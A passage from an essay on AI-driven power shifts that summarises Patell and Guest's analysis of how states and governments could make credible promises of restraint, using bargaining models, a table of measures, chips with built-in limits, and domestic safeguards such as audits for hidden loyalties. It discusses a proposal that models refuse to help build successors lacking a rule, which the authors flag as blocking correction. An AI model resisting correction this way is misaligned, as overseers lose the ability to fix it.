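In their model, a promise binds an aggressive state only if the penalty for breaking it would exceed the gain from domination. In the earlier example of two nuclear powers, if AI freed side 1 from retaliation, it could abandon an even split and gain about 0.43 a year, worth 8.55 in total with δ at 0.95. The penalty would have to be worth more than eight years of everything the two sides were dividing. Damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be that large a penalty, particularly if the country no longer needs partners.

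A large sacrifice in advance does not make a promise of restraint more credible. Suppose side 1 gives up 2 in a gesture of goodwill. Once it has the advantage, it can still gain 8.55 by breaking its promise, because the 2 is gone either way. An aggressive state would also be more eager than a restrained one to make the gesture, since it has more to gain from gaining the advantage without a war.

Patell and Guest therefore look for measures that would make later domination difficult or damaging to whoever attempts it. Several of these measures need technology that does not yet exist.

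| Measure | What it could cost the United States | Why a rival might doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic assurances | Very little | Anyone can make them, and they describe present intentions |
| Appointing officials known for restraint | A narrower choice of candidates | They may change their minds or lose their posts |
| More oversight by Congress of wars, covert action and secret weapons | Speed and secrecy | An attack using AI might be over before Congress could object |
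| AI that refuses to violate other states' sovereignty | Research effort and some useful work | The government could retrain it |
| Chips that prevent dangerous capabilities | Years of development and some useful research | Harmless-looking research could still produce weapons |
| Valuable assets held abroad | Control over those assets | The United States might seize them back or stop needing them |
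| Weapons that work only after an enemy attack | Military flexibility | The United States might build other weapons or deceive the sensors |
| Automatic destruction of key assets after a first strike | The risk of a false alarm | The United States might build replacements without the mechanism |

Whether some of these measures would bind depends on their wording. A 2014 war powers bill, for example, covered combat operations by members of the armed forces that were expected to last more than a week. An attack carried out by AI might involve no soldiers and end in an afternoon, so the president could argue that such a law did not apply.

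Holding assets abroad looks more promising if the assets are AI chips. American companies could keep using the chips remotely, while the host country could destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. To attack without losing the chips, the United States would have to overpower the host and the rival at the same time. But this threat would deter an attack only while the chips remained important, and an advanced economy might replace them quickly.

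The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent for automatic penalties. If a party to the agreement complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned. However, the penalty fell on Iran, which was much weaker than the states imposing it. A state with a decisive advantage would be far more able to escape such a penalty.

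Patell and Guest argue that rivals will probably be uncertain whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether the United States would abuse one, and might also hope to catch up later. Any increase in trust might then be enough to prevent an attack, even if some doubt remained.

The nuclear example supports this. Even if side 2 is certain that AI will free side 1 from retaliation, it will wait as long as it sees at least a 26 percent chance that side 1 will keep to an even split. If it puts the chance of such an advantage at 80 percent, an 8 percent chance of restraint is enough. These figures are low because war in that example would destroy 60 percent of the prize, and modest reassurance works best between rivals who already have strong reasons not to fight. If a war now would destroy only 20 percent of the prize, a side 2 that was certain of the coming advantage would need a 75 percent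 chance of restraint to wait.

### AI as the enforcer

AI might itself enforce promises, since a system that reliably refuses certain orders cannot be bribed or replaced by a more obedient officer. Developers can write rules for a model in a model specification, a document that describes how it should behave. Patell and Guest suggest including respect for other countries' sovereignty, and they compare this to proposals for AI that follows treaties. If all American systems refused to help dominate another state, the government could not use them to do so.

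Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply remove current safeguards. A rival would therefore need assurance about every later version of the model as well as the one it inspected. It would also need to know that no secret data centre held a model without the safeguards. Verifying that might require tracking most of the advanced chips in the United States.

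One proposal is that each model refuse to help build a successor that lacks the rule. This would keep the promise in force even after AI had taken over most AI research. But it would also stop people from correcting a model whose goals were wrong, and it could preserve a bad rule. Patell and Guest regard both as major risks.

Hardware could make a promise harder to undo than software can. Chips could have built-in mechanisms that limit what anyone can train or run on them, although the technology may take several years to develop. Simple limits are also easier to trust than complicated ones. A missile that disables itself over foreign territory needs only its location, while one that fires only in self-defence needs a way to determine who started a war, and its owner would have every reason to feed it false information.

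These proposals reduce the commitment problem only to the extent that they take control away from the side making the promise. If the government can retrain the model or replace the chips, rivals still have to trust the government. Even then, the proposals may help if the change would take months and rivals could see it happening, because they would have time to respond while they were still strong enough.

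### Safeguards inside a country

A domestic faction may need less protection than a foreign state. In the earlier example, the army expected the president's chance of winning a fight to rise from 50 to 95 percent, and no offer could stop the army from striking. If safeguards kept his later chance below about 83 percent, he could offer the army enough to keep the peace. If the two sides always split the surplus from peace evenly, the safeguards would have to keep his chance below about 64 percent. The safeguards can leave the president stronger than the army, but they have to work after he has the AI.

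Forethought and others have proposed safeguards that could help, including shared access to the strongest models, buying AI from more than one company, rules against AI that serves one person, and independent audits. The bargaining models give reason to doubt whether these would still bind after the shift in power, but any answer is an inference from those models.

Shared access is meant to reduce Δ directly, since the president's lead is smaller if parliament, the courts and the armed forces all have models as good as his. But the distinction that Meng and colleagues draw between a benefit and a share of power applies here too. Access through a company's servers is only a benefit, because the company, or a government that controls it, can switch it off. Access becomes a share of power only if the other institutions hold the model's weights and the chips to run it, or can do serious harm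 to anyone who cuts them off. If the surplus is split evenly, the army in the example would wait as long as it thought the chance of losing its access before it could respond was below 31 percent.

Giving several institutions their own copies of a powerful model also has a threat-enhancing effect. An army command that receives one to protect itself from the president could use it to overthrow him. Under Paine's condition, a president might refuse to share for this reason. Some uses are probably safer to share than others. A parliament that can use AI to examine budgets and detect fraud gains more protection than offensive power, while an army that can use it to plan raids gains both.

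Buying from several companies protects a government from depending on one of them. It protects the opposition less, because a president who controls all the contracts may still control all the systems. He can also exclude a company that refuses his terms, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. The arrangement remains a constraint only if the companies stay close competitors and at least some of them can safely refuse. If one company's AI improves itself so fast that the others fall far behind, having several suppliers will not help.

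A rule that AI must obey the law rather than an individual would address the most obvious route to a coup. But if the rule exists only in the model's training, a ruler who takes control of the developer can remove it. The Catch-22 of weak institutions applies here too, because the rule is least secure where nobody can stop a ruler from changing it.

The procedure for changing the rule may matter as much as the rule. Patell and Guest propose public processes for changing the specification of a government's AI model, and audits whenever someone removes one of its guarantees. They have foreign rivals in mind, but the same procedure could give people at home a warning too. If a president ordered a change, everyone would see it, as they would if a ruler cancelled an election, and soldiers and officials could refuse to cooperate before the new model was ready. Under a stronger version, based on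 the English budget rule, a government's right to use its most powerful AI would expire each year unless parliament renewed it. Even this would fail if the government could keep a working copy after that right expired.

Independent audits would mainly improve information. They could find hidden loyalties in AI models and help an honest company show that its models have none. Like weapons inspections, they can deter violations without catching all of them.

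Inspections deter a state only if its rival can still strike. Similarly, an audit deters a plot only while a court can stop a system's deployment, a parliament can cut off its money, or soldiers can refuse the plotters' orders. Auditors therefore need access while a model is still in training and before it controls weapons or police. If they discover a hidden loyalty only after the system controls them, there may be nobody left who can act on their report.
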